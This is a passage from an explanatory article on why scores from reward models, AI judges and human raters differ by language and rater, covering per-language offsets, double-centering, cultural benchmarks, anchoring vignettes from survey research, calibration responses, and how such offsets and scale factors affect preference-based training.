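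The texts may not be exactly equivalent across languages. Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues say they came from Google Translate and that people then checked them and removed prompts with several errors. A translation could make the flaw in a bad response less obvious. The language of the judges' instructions also changed, but that can't fully explain the pattern, because the reward models showed the same pattern and received no instructions.

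### Why accuracy on pairs doesn't reveal the shift

Adding a constant to every score in one language doesn't change the difference between two texts in that language, just as a prompt's offset doesn't change the difference between two responses to it, but it does change how many texts pass a threshold. If scores follow a bell curve and half of all texts pass, raising one language's scores by half a standard deviation lets 69% of its texts pass, and lowering another's by the same amount lets 31% pass. This can happen even if the evaluator ranks every pair within each language correctly.

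On safety prompts, a Llama-based reward model from the Skywork series chose the better response 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With a single threshold set at the median score, 23% of the worse responses passed in English and 67% in Ukrainian. In one example, the worse response accepted the prompt's premise that free speech leads to hate speech. It scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it. Not every response that passed was harmful, because the safety prompts also test for needless refusals.

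The gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates averaged 43 percentage points across the four reward models on difficult chat, and 20 on reasoning. Even where accuracy on pairs was above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points. Accuracy was usually lower than that, though. Each evaluator averaged between 80% and 91% across the languages on chat and safety, and one reward model's accuracy on Hebrew chat was only 56%.

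Tests on pairs of responses reveal some language problems. Gureja and colleagues found that accuracy fell by an average of 3% outside English for AI judges and by more than 8% for other types of evaluator. Every evaluator sometimes picked a different response in another language than in English.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two newer judges:

| Judge | Prompts | Highest minus lowest language average, on the 1–5 scale | Gap in acceptance rates, in percentage points |
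|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 0.63 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Difficult chat | 0.55 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Difficult chat | 0.71 | 29.7 |

In all four cases, languages with less training data tended to get higher scores. The researchers call the two newer models frontier judges, but neither was among the strongest models of 2026, and Qwen3-32B is less than half the size of two of the original judges. The bias persisted in these newer models, but the results don't show whether the best current ones have it.

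### Does uncertainty raise the scores?

Language models usually perform worse in languages with less training data, so one might expect lower scores there, not higher ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model is less certain what good text looks like in an unfamiliar language and therefore applies a looser standard. They measured uncertainty by how surprising each response was to the language model underlying the reward model:

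surprise = −(sum of log P(token, given the prompt and the text so far))

Models split text into pieces called tokens, and they split unfamiliar languages into more of them. This hides the difference in an average per token, so the researchers used the total. For one reward model, the Hebrew texts had 2.6 times the total surprise of the English ones, but almost the same surprise per token.

When scores were averaged over all the reward models and categories, languages with more surprising text got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.81. The pattern was less regular across the 16 combinations of model and category, where the correlation averaged 0.38. Nine of these correlations were significantly positive and one was significantly negative. A different measure, how much five repeated judgments by the same AI judge disagreed, gave correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 for the two judges tested.

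Surprise didn't account for the whole shift, since knowing the language still significantly improved predictions of the score in 15 of the 16 combinations after the researchers controlled for surprise. If surprise itself raised scores, it should also do so within each language, but on difficult chat, more surprising responses scored higher in all 23 languages with one reward model and lower in all 23 with another.

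These results don't rule out uncertainty as the main cause, because knowing the language would still help to predict scores if total surprise measures uncertainty imperfectly. Within one language, total surprise also increases with length, so the comparison may partly show whether a reward model favors long responses.

Another possibility is that evaluators use a narrower range of scores in unfamiliar languages because they can't tell good responses from bad ones as well. Here is a made-up example:

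| Language | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Hindi, if all scores rise | 5 | 3 |
| Hindi, if the range narrows | 4 | 3 |

The worse response gains half a point in both Hindi rows, so an experiment that scores only worse responses can't tell the two explanations apart. The reward models' scores did vary less in Hindi, Persian and Turkish, with a standard deviation of about 4.7 compared with 5.9 in English, which is consistent with a narrower range but doesn't prove it. Comparing how the scores of both responses change between languages would show which explanation is right. The right correction depends on the answer. In the last row, subtracting half a point from all Hindi scores would correct the worse response but leave the better one a full point too low.

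### Subtracting a constant for each language

The simplest correction takes the difference between a language's average score and the overall average, and subtracts it from each score in that language. This has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each language. In Zhou and colleagues' data, it reduced the average gap in acceptance rates from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points. They estimated and tested the correction on the same texts, so it would probably work less well on new ones. With only 100 texts per language in each category, some of the remaining gap may be due to chance.

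The constants need to come from texts of equal quality in each language, such as translations. If a chatbot writes worse in Hindi than in English, subtracting the average score of its own Hindi responses would hide the problem, much as reference centering hid real differences between prompts. Separate thresholds also require reliably identifying each text's language.

Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, faced a similar problem with scores for how closely a response matches the meaning of a reference answer. Accurate translations got systematically different scores depending on the language pair. One correction subtracts a constant for each pair. The other replaces each score with its percentile among sample scores for that pair, which can also correct for differences between pairs in the range of scores.

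### Making judges agree across languages

AI judges can also differ in which languages they score higher. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six AI judges give scores from 0 to 100 to AI agents' work on 55 programming tasks, with instructions in eight languages. GPT-4o's average score was 36 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11 points lower in Spanish. In seven of the 15 pairs of judges, which judge gave the higher average score depended on the language.

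Their correction, double-centering, estimates how far each judge departs from its usual level in a particular language, after allowing for how all the judges score that language:

departure = judge's average in the language − judge's overall average − all judges' average in the language + overall average

Subtracting the departure from the judge's scores in that language gives the corrected scores. Here is an example with two judges:

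| Judge | English, raw | Spanish, raw | English, corrected | Spanish, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

Judge A's average across both languages is 65, the judges' average in English is 65, and the average of all scores is 60. A's departure in English is therefore 80 − 65 − 65 + 60 = 10. After the correction, A is 10 points above B in both languages.

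Mahmood and colleagues measured how similarly the judges ranked in different languages, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correction raised agreement from 0.650 to 0.902 on tasks they hadn't used to estimate it.

This agreement doesn't show that the corrected scores are right. On the data used to estimate the correction, double-centering always puts the judges in the same order in every language, even if the original scores are random. The high agreement on new tasks shows that the judges' departures are stable, but they can still reflect real skill. If one judge is better at noticing errors when it works in Spanish, the correction removes that advantage. The ranking is also based on how high the judges score the work, which the paper calls skill but which could equally be leniency.

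Double-centering also does not remove a shift that all the judges share. In the example, the average is 10 points lower in Spanish than in English both before and after the correction. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that correcting a shared shift requires an outside standard, such as human ratings. This is a serious limitation if most evaluators favor the same languages, as Zhou and colleagues found.

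Mahmood and colleagues' strongest evidence for validity is a comparison with human preferences from M-RewardBench. They averaged five judges' score differences between the two responses to each prompt, and agreement with people rose from 68.7% to 76.6% after the correction. But the departures in each language add up to zero across the judges, so subtracting them shouldn't change the average. The paper doesn't explain where the gain came from. Rounding is one possible cause, because exact ties counted as disagreement and a tiny rounding error could break them.

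Adjusting each language's scores by a constant, however well chosen, would leave differences that depend on the individual text. After subtracting each language's average, Zhou and colleagues split the remaining variation in reward scores into two parts. On average, 81.2% came from some texts scoring higher than others in every language. The other 18.8% was interaction between language and text, meaning that a particular text scored unusually high or low in a particular language. This interaction share ranged from 10.8% to 25.3% across the four reward models.

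Suppose translation into Hindi leaves one response's score unchanged and raises another's by a point. Subtracting the average rise of half a point leaves the first score half a point too low and the second half a point too high. Double-centering has the same limitation, because it subtracts one constant per judge and language. Some of the difference in how translation changes the two scores may be justified, since some translations are better than others, but subtracting a constant cannot remove the rest.

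### Knowing a language and knowing a culture

An evaluator can process a language well and still misjudge what is appropriate in its speakers' culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts on ten cultures. It covers everyday knowledge, values, safety and language, including idioms. The evaluator picks the one culturally appropriate response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The best evaluator, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, averaged 76.5%, ranging from 69.9% for Arabic to 83.4% for German. Values were the hardest subject.

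Suppose an evaluator scores answers about what to do before entering a Japanese home. Asking in both English and Japanese would help to separate a language offset from ignorance of the culture:

| Result | Likely cause | Would subtracting a constant help? |
|---|---|---|
| It prefers the right answer in both languages but gives both answers higher scores in Japanese | Language offset | Yes |
| It prefers the wrong answer in both languages | Ignorance of the culture | No |
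| It prefers the right answer only in English | Poor understanding of Japanese, or a bad translation | No |

CARB's main test uses each culture's own language, so the low result for Arabic could come from either poor Arabic or poor knowledge of Arab countries. It also labels cultures by language, so "Arabic" combines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan. M-RewardBench keeps the content the same across languages, but it excludes prompts about English-specific concepts that were hard to translate, so it is a weak test of cultural knowledge.

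In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed one thing at a time in 100 responses for each of three cultures. Changing the cultural content, such as replacing a claim that Chinese people value group harmony with one that they value individual independence, should change the score. Translating or rephrasing the response, or removing the culture's name, should not. The best evaluators' scores changed most when the content changed. The weaker evaluators' scores changed more with the other edits, so some of their apparent cultural judgment depended on the language or the culture's name.

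The researchers also tested whether reward scores stayed consistent when they translated the responses into ten languages but left the prompt in its original language. Their measure was

consistency = e^(−k × |difference in score|)

where k sets how quickly consistency falls as the difference grows. Better evaluators were generally more consistent, but all of them varied with the language, and two showed a bias toward English. That seems to conflict with the low English scores that Zhou and colleagues found, but they translated the prompt as well. If someone asks a question in Chinese, an answer in Spanish may deserve a lower score because the person may not be able to read it.

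The formula also makes reward models hard to compare. With a k of 1, a difference of half a point gives a consistency of 0.61. An otherwise identical model whose scores are all twice as large has a consistency of 0.37, unless k is adjusted for its range.

A reward model's cultural knowledge seems to matter separately from its general multilingual ability. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models, the reward models' CARB results explained more than 60% of the variation in ratings of the policy's answers to cultural questions, while their M-RewardBench results explained less than 10%. GPT-4o gave the ratings and had also helped to write and translate CARB's prompts, so part of CARB's advantage may reflect how GPT-4o portrays the cultures.

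## Correcting scale use with anchoring vignettes

Correcting people's ratings requires material whose level is the same for everyone who rates it, just as correcting an AI evaluator's scores by language requires texts that are equally good in every language. Survey researchers often write this material themselves, in the form of anchoring vignettes. An anchoring vignette is a short fixed description, usually of an imaginary person, that all respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. If two respondents rate the same vignette differently, researchers conclude that the two use the scale differently and adjust their other answers accordingly.

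### Political influence in China and Mexico

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) presented the method as a response to a problem described by the economist Amartya Sen. Kerala has the longest life expectancy of any Indian state but also the highest rate of reported illness. States with poor medical facilities, such as Bihar, have the lowest rates of reported illness. People's own reports would therefore make Bihar look healthier than Kerala.

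In 2002 the researchers asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five possible answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

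The respondents also rated how much say five imaginary people had, all of whom lacked clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and will probably win. At the other extreme, Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in the government cares and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses. King and colleagues compared each self-rating with the same person's vignette ratings, and by this measure the Mexicans had more say than the Chinese.

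### Recoding a rating by its place among the vignettes

The simplest correction replaces each rating with its position relative to the person's own vignette ratings. With two vignettes there are five possible positions:

| Position of the rating | Recoded value |
|---|---|
| Below the lower vignette | 1 |
| Equal to the lower vignette | 2 |
| Between the two | 3 |
| Equal to the higher vignette | 4 |
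| Above the higher vignette | 5 |

Suppose Ruth and Omar use a scale from 1 to 10. Ruth gives response A a 7, and Omar gives response B a 5. Both also rate two vignettes, one describing a mediocre response and one describing a good response:

| Rater | Mediocre vignette | Good vignette | Response | Raw rating | Recoded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 8 | A | 7 | 3 |
| Omar | 2 | 4 | B | 5 | 5 |

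Ruth considers A worse than the good vignette, while Omar considers B better than it. So B ranks above A after recoding, even though its raw rating was lower.

J vignettes give 2J + 1 positions. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality*, for example, used three vignettes to turn a five-point scale into a seven-point one. The new scale doesn't always separate people better. Someone who rates the three vignettes 1, 3 and 5 can't rate anything below the lowest vignette or above the highest, so only five of the seven values are possible.

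Ties cause more trouble. If Omar had given both vignettes a 4, a rating of 3 would still become a 1 and a rating of 5 would still become a 5. But a rating of 4 could become a 2, 3 or 4, because it equals both vignettes. People sometimes rate the vignettes in the wrong order. King and colleagues treat misordered vignettes as tied, so ratings below or above both keep their values, and the rest remain ambiguous.

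The recoded values rank responses but don't show how far apart they are, and recoding discards some of the distinctions each rater made. Ruth's ratings of 5, 6 and 7 would all become 3, so a developer who trained a reward model only on recoded values would lose Ruth's preferences among those responses.

If the linear equation from the first section holds and there is no noise, two vignettes are enough to keep the distances too:

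position = (rating − lower vignette) / (higher vignette − lower vignette)

This sets the mediocre vignette to 0 and the good one to 1. Response A gets (7 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.75, and response B gets (5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 1.5. The formula removes the offset and the scale factor, but it becomes unstable when a rater gives the vignettes similar ratings. For example, if the vignettes get a 4 and a 5, a response rated 6 has a position of 2. If the rater had given the higher vignette a 6 instead, the position would fall to 1.

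### Thresholds that vary from person to person

Recoding requires everyone to rate the vignettes, and it has no way to allow for careless answers. King and colleagues therefore also developed a statistical model. In the model, each person perceives their own level with some random error and then compares it with a series of thresholds:

perceived level = actual level + error

answer = k if the perceived level is between threshold k − 1 and threshold k

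The thresholds depend on the person's characteristics, V, such as country, age and education:

threshold 1 = γ₁ × V

threshold k = threshold (k − 1) + exp(γₖ × V)

The γ terms are estimated weights, and the exponential keeps each threshold above the previous one. Each vignette has a fixed level, θ, which people also perceive with error and compare with the same thresholds.

Self-ratings alone can't separate levels from thresholds, because raising both by the same amount leaves the answers unchanged. The vignettes make it possible to separate them because θ doesn't vary by country, so vignette ratings can differ between countries only through the thresholds.

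A standard model without the vignettes estimated the Chinese respondents' political influence to be 0.67 units above that of Mexicans of the same age, sex and education. Adding the vignettes changed the estimate to 0.36 units below. The first threshold, between "no say at all" and "little say", was 1.06 units lower for the Chinese respondents than for the Mexicans. At a level of influence where a Mexican would have a 50% chance of reporting at least a little say, a similar Chinese person would have an 86% chance.

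The model predicts thresholds from respondents' characteristics, so a survey can show the vignettes to only some respondents, or even to a separate sample. But two people with the same characteristics get the same thresholds, even if one is much stricter. The model is therefore suitable for comparing countries but not for correcting an individual rater's scores.

### The two assumptions

Both versions of the method need two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. It fails if, for example, someone who feels inferior to the people in the vignettes requires more influence to rate themselves as having "a lot of say" than to rate those people that way. Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives the same level of the measured variable in a given vignette, apart from random error.

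Vignette equivalence can fail even for concrete descriptions. King and colleagues considered describing a healthy person as someone who could run 20 km. In interviews, some people in sub-Saharan Africa said that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill. They would therefore have rated the 20 km runner as less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

Vignette equivalence requires people to perceive the person described in a vignette in the same way. Their ratings of that person can still differ, and the method exists to correct those differences. From the ratings alone, a shift in how one group perceives all the vignettes looks the same as a shift in its thresholds. DIF tests have the same problem with anchors.

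### Checking the corrections against other evidence

King and colleagues tested the method on eyesight, which researchers can measure directly. People in China and Slovakia rated their own difficulty in recognizing someone across a road, and many also took an eye-chart test. The uncorrected self-ratings did not differ significantly between the countries, but the eye charts and the corrected self-ratings both showed worse vision in China. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The test compares only two countries, and because the eye charts and self-ratings use different scales, it can confirm the direction of the difference but not its size.

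*Vignettes and Self-Reports of Work Disability* (Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest, 2007) applied the method to an unexpected difference between the Netherlands and the United States. Among people aged 45 to 54, 37% of the Dutch but only 18% of Americans said a health problem limited the work they could do, although the Dutch had lower rates of most of the diseases the study compared. Respondents in both countries rated 15 vignettes about pain, emotional problems and heart disease. One described a worker with occasional back pain but none for several months. About 38% of Americans said she was not limited at all, compared with 25% of the Dutch.

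The researchers then estimated how many Dutch people aged 51 to 64 would report a disability if they used American thresholds:

| Vignettes used | Dutch rate | American rate | Share of the original gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 22.7% | – |
| All 15 | 28.3% | 22.8% | 58% |
| Emotional problems only | 24.3% | 22.8% | 89% |
| Pain only | 28.2% | 22.8% | 59% |
| Heart disease only | 32.9% | 22.8% | 23% |

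Differences in scale use seem to explain more than half of the gap, but the estimate depends heavily on the subject of the vignettes. People may have different thresholds for different health problems, or respondents in the two countries may perceive some of the vignettes differently. The study assumed response consistency and didn't test it.

*Validating the Use of Vignettes for Subjective Threshold Scales* (Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues, 2007) reports a more direct test, using a survey of students at an Irish university. The students reported how many drinks they had on a typical day when they drank and rated their drinking as mild, moderate, some cause for concern, excessive or extreme. They used the same labels to rate vignettes about someone who had a given number of drinks on a night out.

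Among students who had 7 to 9 drinks, 19.6% called their own drinking excessive or extreme, and 19.2% said the same about a vignette character who had 7 to 10. Among all students, 38.7% gave the character's drinking one of those labels. Heavy drinkers were therefore lenient towards both themselves and others, as response consistency predicts. The match was less close for the label "mild", which 6.6% of the heavy drinkers gave to their own drinking but only 1.0% gave to the character's.

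Correcting for differences in thresholds raised the correlation between the students' self-assessments and their reported number of drinks from 0.64 to 0.73. A formal test rejected a model that assumed both response consistency and that the number of drinks perfectly measures drinking behavior. The test can't show which assumption failed, but Van Soest and colleagues think the second is more likely to be wrong, because the number of drinks per occasion doesn't measure how often someone drinks.

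The most negative evidence comes from *Slipping Anchor* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011). It used a survey of older people in England that included ratings of three vignettes on memory and concentration and three on mobility. The survey also included tests of memory and other mental skills, a timed walk and questions about specific everyday tasks. After allowing for these measures, *Slipping Anchor* estimated the thresholds people used for their own health and compared them with those they used for the vignettes. Response consistency requires the two sets to be the same, but they differed for both mental functioning and mobility.

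One likely cause was that some people had a motive to describe their own health as worse. People under 65 who weren't working reported more mental difficulty than others with the same test results, but they weren't stricter when rating the vignettes. The vignettes therefore couldn't correct for any wish to justify not working. The tests may also have missed real problems. A weaker comparison, which allows for some such gaps, still rejected response consistency for mobility but not for mental functioning.

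If respondents all perceive two vignettes in the same way, the perceived difference between them should not depend on the respondent's age, wealth, education or other characteristics. Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested this and found that it did in both areas of health. More than 93% of respondents had ranked the vignettes consistently with the intended order, so checking the order isn't enough to establish vignette equivalence.

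The correction also slightly weakened the overall agreement between estimates from self-ratings and those from the other measures. Their correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.46 for mental functioning and from 0.42 to 0.40 for mobility.

The wording of the vignettes may partly explain why the method worked better for drinking. "Five or six drinks" leaves less room for interpretation than "often makes mistakes", a phrase from one of the English vignettes. Bago d'Uva and colleagues recommend describing specific activities and exactly how often problems occur. They also suggest putting the vignettes before the self-ratings, so that respondents settle on one way of using the scale.

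### Students' ratings of their teachers

In most vignette studies, people rate themselves. PISA, an international study of 15-year-old students, is closer to AI feedback because students rate someone else. In 2012 they answered questions about their teachers, and the questionnaire included vignettes about imaginary teachers.

*Comparisons of student perceptions of teachers performance in the classroom (2018)* used these vignettes to estimate each country's standards for judging how well a teacher manages a class. The standards differed significantly, and adjusting for them substantially improved the correlations between countries' average ratings and external variables. As in the dispute over value surveys, a better correlation between national averages doesn't show that the adjusted ratings are right for each country.

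*Effects of Anchoring Vignettes on Comparability and Predictive Validity of Student Self-Reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme) examined the same vignettes in 64 cultures and concluded that the ratings reflect valid individual and cultural differences. Students in one country may rate an imaginary teacher lower because they rarely give high marks, in which case the correction should remove the difference. They could also rate the teacher lower because they expect teachers to keep stricter order. The lower rating then reflects their values, and the correction removes that difference too.

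Vignettes also take time to read. In *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) say that text vignettes are complex, burden respondents and often violate the method's assumptions. They developed versions that show different levels of health in pictures.

### Calibration questions

The economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues have developed a related method for surveys of well-being, using calibration questions designed to have the same answer for everyone. For example, a survey could show all respondents the same gray square and ask how dark it is from 0 to 100. If one person says 40 and another says 60, they probably use the numbers differently, since neither has much reason to care about the square.

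Equivalence is more plausible for such a question than for a story about an imaginary person. But using it to correct ratings of happiness assumes that each person uses numbers the same way when rating the gray square and when rating their happiness. The square would help if someone avoids the ends of every scale, but not if they are only reluctant to call themselves very happy. Kapteyn and colleagues found that even vignettes about different health problems implied very different corrections, which is a reason for caution.

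### Calibration responses for AI feedback

People who rate AI responses are judging texts, not themselves, so developers don't need to describe an imaginary person. They can have all raters score the same small set of responses to the same prompts. These calibration responses would link raters as shared items do in item response theory, but the developer would also choose them to represent particular levels of quality.

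The reference set in the Measuring Hate Speech project did part of this, but the researchers estimated the level of each comment from the ratings, whereas a vignette correction assumes that everyone perceives the same level in a given vignette.

Response consistency is more plausible for AI feedback than for health surveys. A rater has no job or self-image to protect when judging a chatbot's answer, and the calibration responses are the same kind of text as the other responses being rated. Response consistency could still fail if raters recognize the calibration responses and take more care over them, so developers should mix them in without labels and use actual responses rather than descriptions such as "a helpful answer with one mistake".

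Whether equivalence holds depends on the subject. It is plausible for a response that gets three of five sums wrong, provided that raters notice the errors. If Omar misses them and gives the response a 9, the correction will treat him as lenient and lower all his ratings, even though his problem is poor arithmetic. An AI judge that misses a factual error would cause the same mistake. Pointing out the errors would help raters perceive the same level of quality, but it would make the calibration responses less like ordinary ones, where nobody points out errors.

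On contested subjects, a correction can erase the opinion the developer wanted to collect. Take the earlier joke about religion, which Ruth rates 2 out of 5 because she is strict and Omar because he finds it offensive. The developer can choose a neutral text or another religious joke as the lower calibration response:

| Lower calibration response | Rater | Lower response | Higher response | Joke | Recoded value |
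|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dull but correct answer | Ruth | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A dull but correct answer | Omar | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| A second joke about religion | Ruth | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A second joke about religion | Omar | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

When the neutral text is the vignette, the corrected ratings show that Omar thinks less of the joke than Ruth does. This difference disappears when the vignette is the second joke, which offends Omar even more, because the method assumes that both raters perceive the second joke alike and treats his low rating of it as a habit of scale use.

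Neutral calibration responses aren't a complete solution, because people may be stricter about some things than others, as the interview reviewers in Zhang and Esposito's study showed. If a developer wants to correct ratings of religious jokes, responses on neutral subjects may not reveal how strictly people rate those jokes, but people may perceive responses on similar subjects differently from one another. If both kinds of response imply similar corrections, the developer can be more confident in them. Otherwise, it would be safer to report the ratings with and without the correction.

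Developers could check an AI judge by having it rescore the same set of calibration responses whenever the model or its instructions change. This should reveal a shift like the one between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on the Portuguese essays before it affects anyone's marks. The set should include both weak and strong responses, because some judges are strict only with strong ones. Translating the set would allow the same check across languages.

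### How many calibration responses, and which ones

King and colleagues typically used five to seven vignettes but found that the first two or three gave much of the benefit if the vignettes' levels were close to the respondents' own. One vignette is enough to identify their statistical model. Without noise, one calibration response can determine an individual rater's offset, and two can determine both an offset and a scale factor. A third lets researchers check whether the linear equation fits.

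Real ratings are noisy, so correcting individual raters takes more calibration ratings. Suppose the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The average of four calibration ratings then has a standard error of 0.4. If raters' true offsets have a standard deviation of only 0.3, subtracting each rater's estimated offset adds more error than it removes. With 16 calibration ratings, the standard error falls to 0.2 and the correction helps. Alternatively, the developer could subtract only part of the estimated offset. With four ratings, the best share to subtract is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4²), or 36%.

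Calibration responses are most informative when their quality falls where raters' thresholds differ. If one group gives at least a 4 to any response with a quality above 2.0 and another requires 2.6, the groups will rate a response of quality 2.3 differently, but both will give a nearly perfect response a 5. A developer who plans to keep responses rated 4 or higher should therefore choose several calibration responses close to that cutoff.

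Health surveys follow similar rules. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* used four vignettes for a five-point scale, each placed between two neighboring answers. *Correcting bias in self-rated quality of life* dropped the most severe vignette from an earlier set because it had produced a floor effect in a healthy population. In the comparison of China and Mexico, the five vignettes covered a narrow part of the scale, from 0.62 to 1.28 units, and King and colleagues thought new ones would be most useful at the extremes.

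The proportion of extra work depends mostly on how many ordinary responses each person rates. Suppose 200 raters each judge 50 ordinary responses and six calibration responses. The calibration responses add 1,200 ratings to 10,000, or 12%. If each person judged 500 ordinary responses, the increase would be 1.2%. A developer who only wants to compare groups could show the calibration responses to a random quarter of the raters, which would reduce the 12% to 3% but wouldn't allow corrections for individuals.

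Placing a few calibration responses at the start would help raters settle on a way of using the scale, as Bago d'Uva and colleagues suggest for surveys. Spreading the rest randomly through the work would show whether a rater becomes stricter over time.

Finally, the developer should test the correction on responses that weren't used to estimate it. Experts could count the factual errors in these responses, and the developer could check whether the corrected ratings track the counts better than the raw ratings do. If they don't, as happened with the health ratings in England, the raw ratings are the better choice for that task.

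## What happens when incomparable scores are used in training

Developers don't always need to correct scores before training on them. Some training methods compare only responses to the same prompt, so an offset added to all of that prompt's scores has no effect. In methods that pool responses to many prompts, this offset determines which prompts the policy learns most from. Scale factors cause problems for more training methods, as do offsets that differ between responses to the same prompt.

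### Why a prompt's offset cancels

The usual training objective favors responses with high scores and penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point, the reference policy. For one prompt, training maximizes

objective = Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here r(y) is the score of response y, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are its probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

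π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

objective = β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The policy can't change Z, and a KL divergence is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*. For two responses to the same prompt, this means

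odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested whether such offsets affect training by subtracting a different constant from each prompt's scores beforehand. The subtraction alone did not change the results.

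An offset can still make training noisier. Suppose a prompt's two responses score 101 and 102. An update based only on the 101 response would make it more likely, although it is the worse one. These errors cancel over many samples, but subtracting the prompt's average score before each update avoids most of them.

A scale factor doesn't cancel. If all of one prompt's scores are multiplied by a, the exponent becomes a × r(y) / β, which is the same as training on the original scores with a penalty of β / a. Suppose responses A and B are equally likely before training, A scores one point higher and β is 0.5. The trained policy chooses A over B 88% of the time. Doubling the scores raises this to 98%.

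In an earlier example, a reward model scored two spellings of an answer 3.9 points apart and two pieces of medical advice 0.4 points apart, because raters agreed more about the spelling. With equal starting odds and a β of 0.5, the best policy would choose the correct spelling more than 99.9% of the time and the preferred medical advice 69% of the time. This difference is sensible if raters split because the two pieces of advice were about equally good. But if they split because medical advice is hard to judge, training changes the policy less on the medical question than on the spelling, even though a better answer to the medical question may matter more.

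The formula assumes that the policy can adjust to each prompt separately. Real language models use the same parameters for all prompts, so a prompt with a large scale factor also has more influence over how the model answers other prompts.

### Methods that pool responses to different prompts

Reward-weighted regression is a simpler way to train on scores. The developer samples responses from the reference policy and trains the model to imitate them, giving each one a weight of exp(r / β). Take the earlier tax answers and poems, with a β of 1:

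| Response | Score | Weight | Share of total weight | Share after normalizing within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax answer 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Tax answer 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 3.5% | 36.6% |
| Poem 1 | 4 | 54.6 | 25.6% | 13.4% |
| Poem 2 | 5 | 148.4 | 69.6% | 36.6% |

The poems get 95% of the weight because their scores are three points higher, and pairwise training leaves that difference arbitrary. With a β of 0.5, they would get 99.8%.

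If the policy could learn each prompt separately, this wouldn't matter in the end. An offset of c multiplies all the weights for a prompt by exp(c / β), but the best policy for that prompt depends only on the ratios between the weights. With enough data, that policy is again π*. But with shared parameters and limited training, the model would mostly learn to write poems.

The repair is to divide each weight by the sum of the weights for the same prompt:

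weight = exp(r(y) / β) / sum of exp(r / β) over the sampled responses to the prompt

This removes the offset and gives each prompt half the total weight, as in the last column. It needs at least two responses per prompt, since a single response would get a weight of 1 whatever its score. It does not remove the scale factor.

If score levels contain real information, normalizing discards it. If both tax answers are wrong, a model trained on normalized scores spends half its training imitating wrong answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that raw score levels help to select good responses, which suggests that normalizing can lose useful information.

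Filtering by a threshold is even more sensitive to offsets, because an offset can remove a prompt from training. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) examines training that keeps only acceptable responses. Averaging the updates over the passing responses to each prompt approximately maximizes the average of log p, where p is the probability that a response to the prompt passes. Raising one prompt's pass rate from 1% to 2% then counts as much as raising another's from 50% to 100%. If a reward model's score determines which responses pass, an offset changes p and therefore how much the prompt influences training.

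Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs only the order within the prompt, so neither constant matters. According to Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, the probability of a response becomes

new probability = n × original probability × (share of responses it beats)^(n − 1)

When the highest-scoring of four sampled responses is selected, a response that scores higher than 90% of the model's responses to that prompt becomes 2.9 times as likely, and one that scores higher than half of them becomes half as likely. If a developer then trains on the selected responses, each prompt contributes one example, however large its scores are.

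### Offsets that the policy can choose

Suppose a reward model scores answers in Hindi one point higher than equally good answers in English. If the policy can reply to a prompt in either language, this offset doesn't cancel, because it applies to some responses to the prompt and not others. With a β of 0.5, it multiplies the odds of answering in Hindi by e², or 7.4. A policy that initially answered in Hindi 10% of the time would end up doing so 45% of the time. With a β of 0.25, the figure would be 86%.

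Subtracting the prompt's average score wouldn't help, because the Hindi answers would still score a point higher. The developer would have to adjust the scores for the language of the response, or reward the policy for using the language the user asked for.

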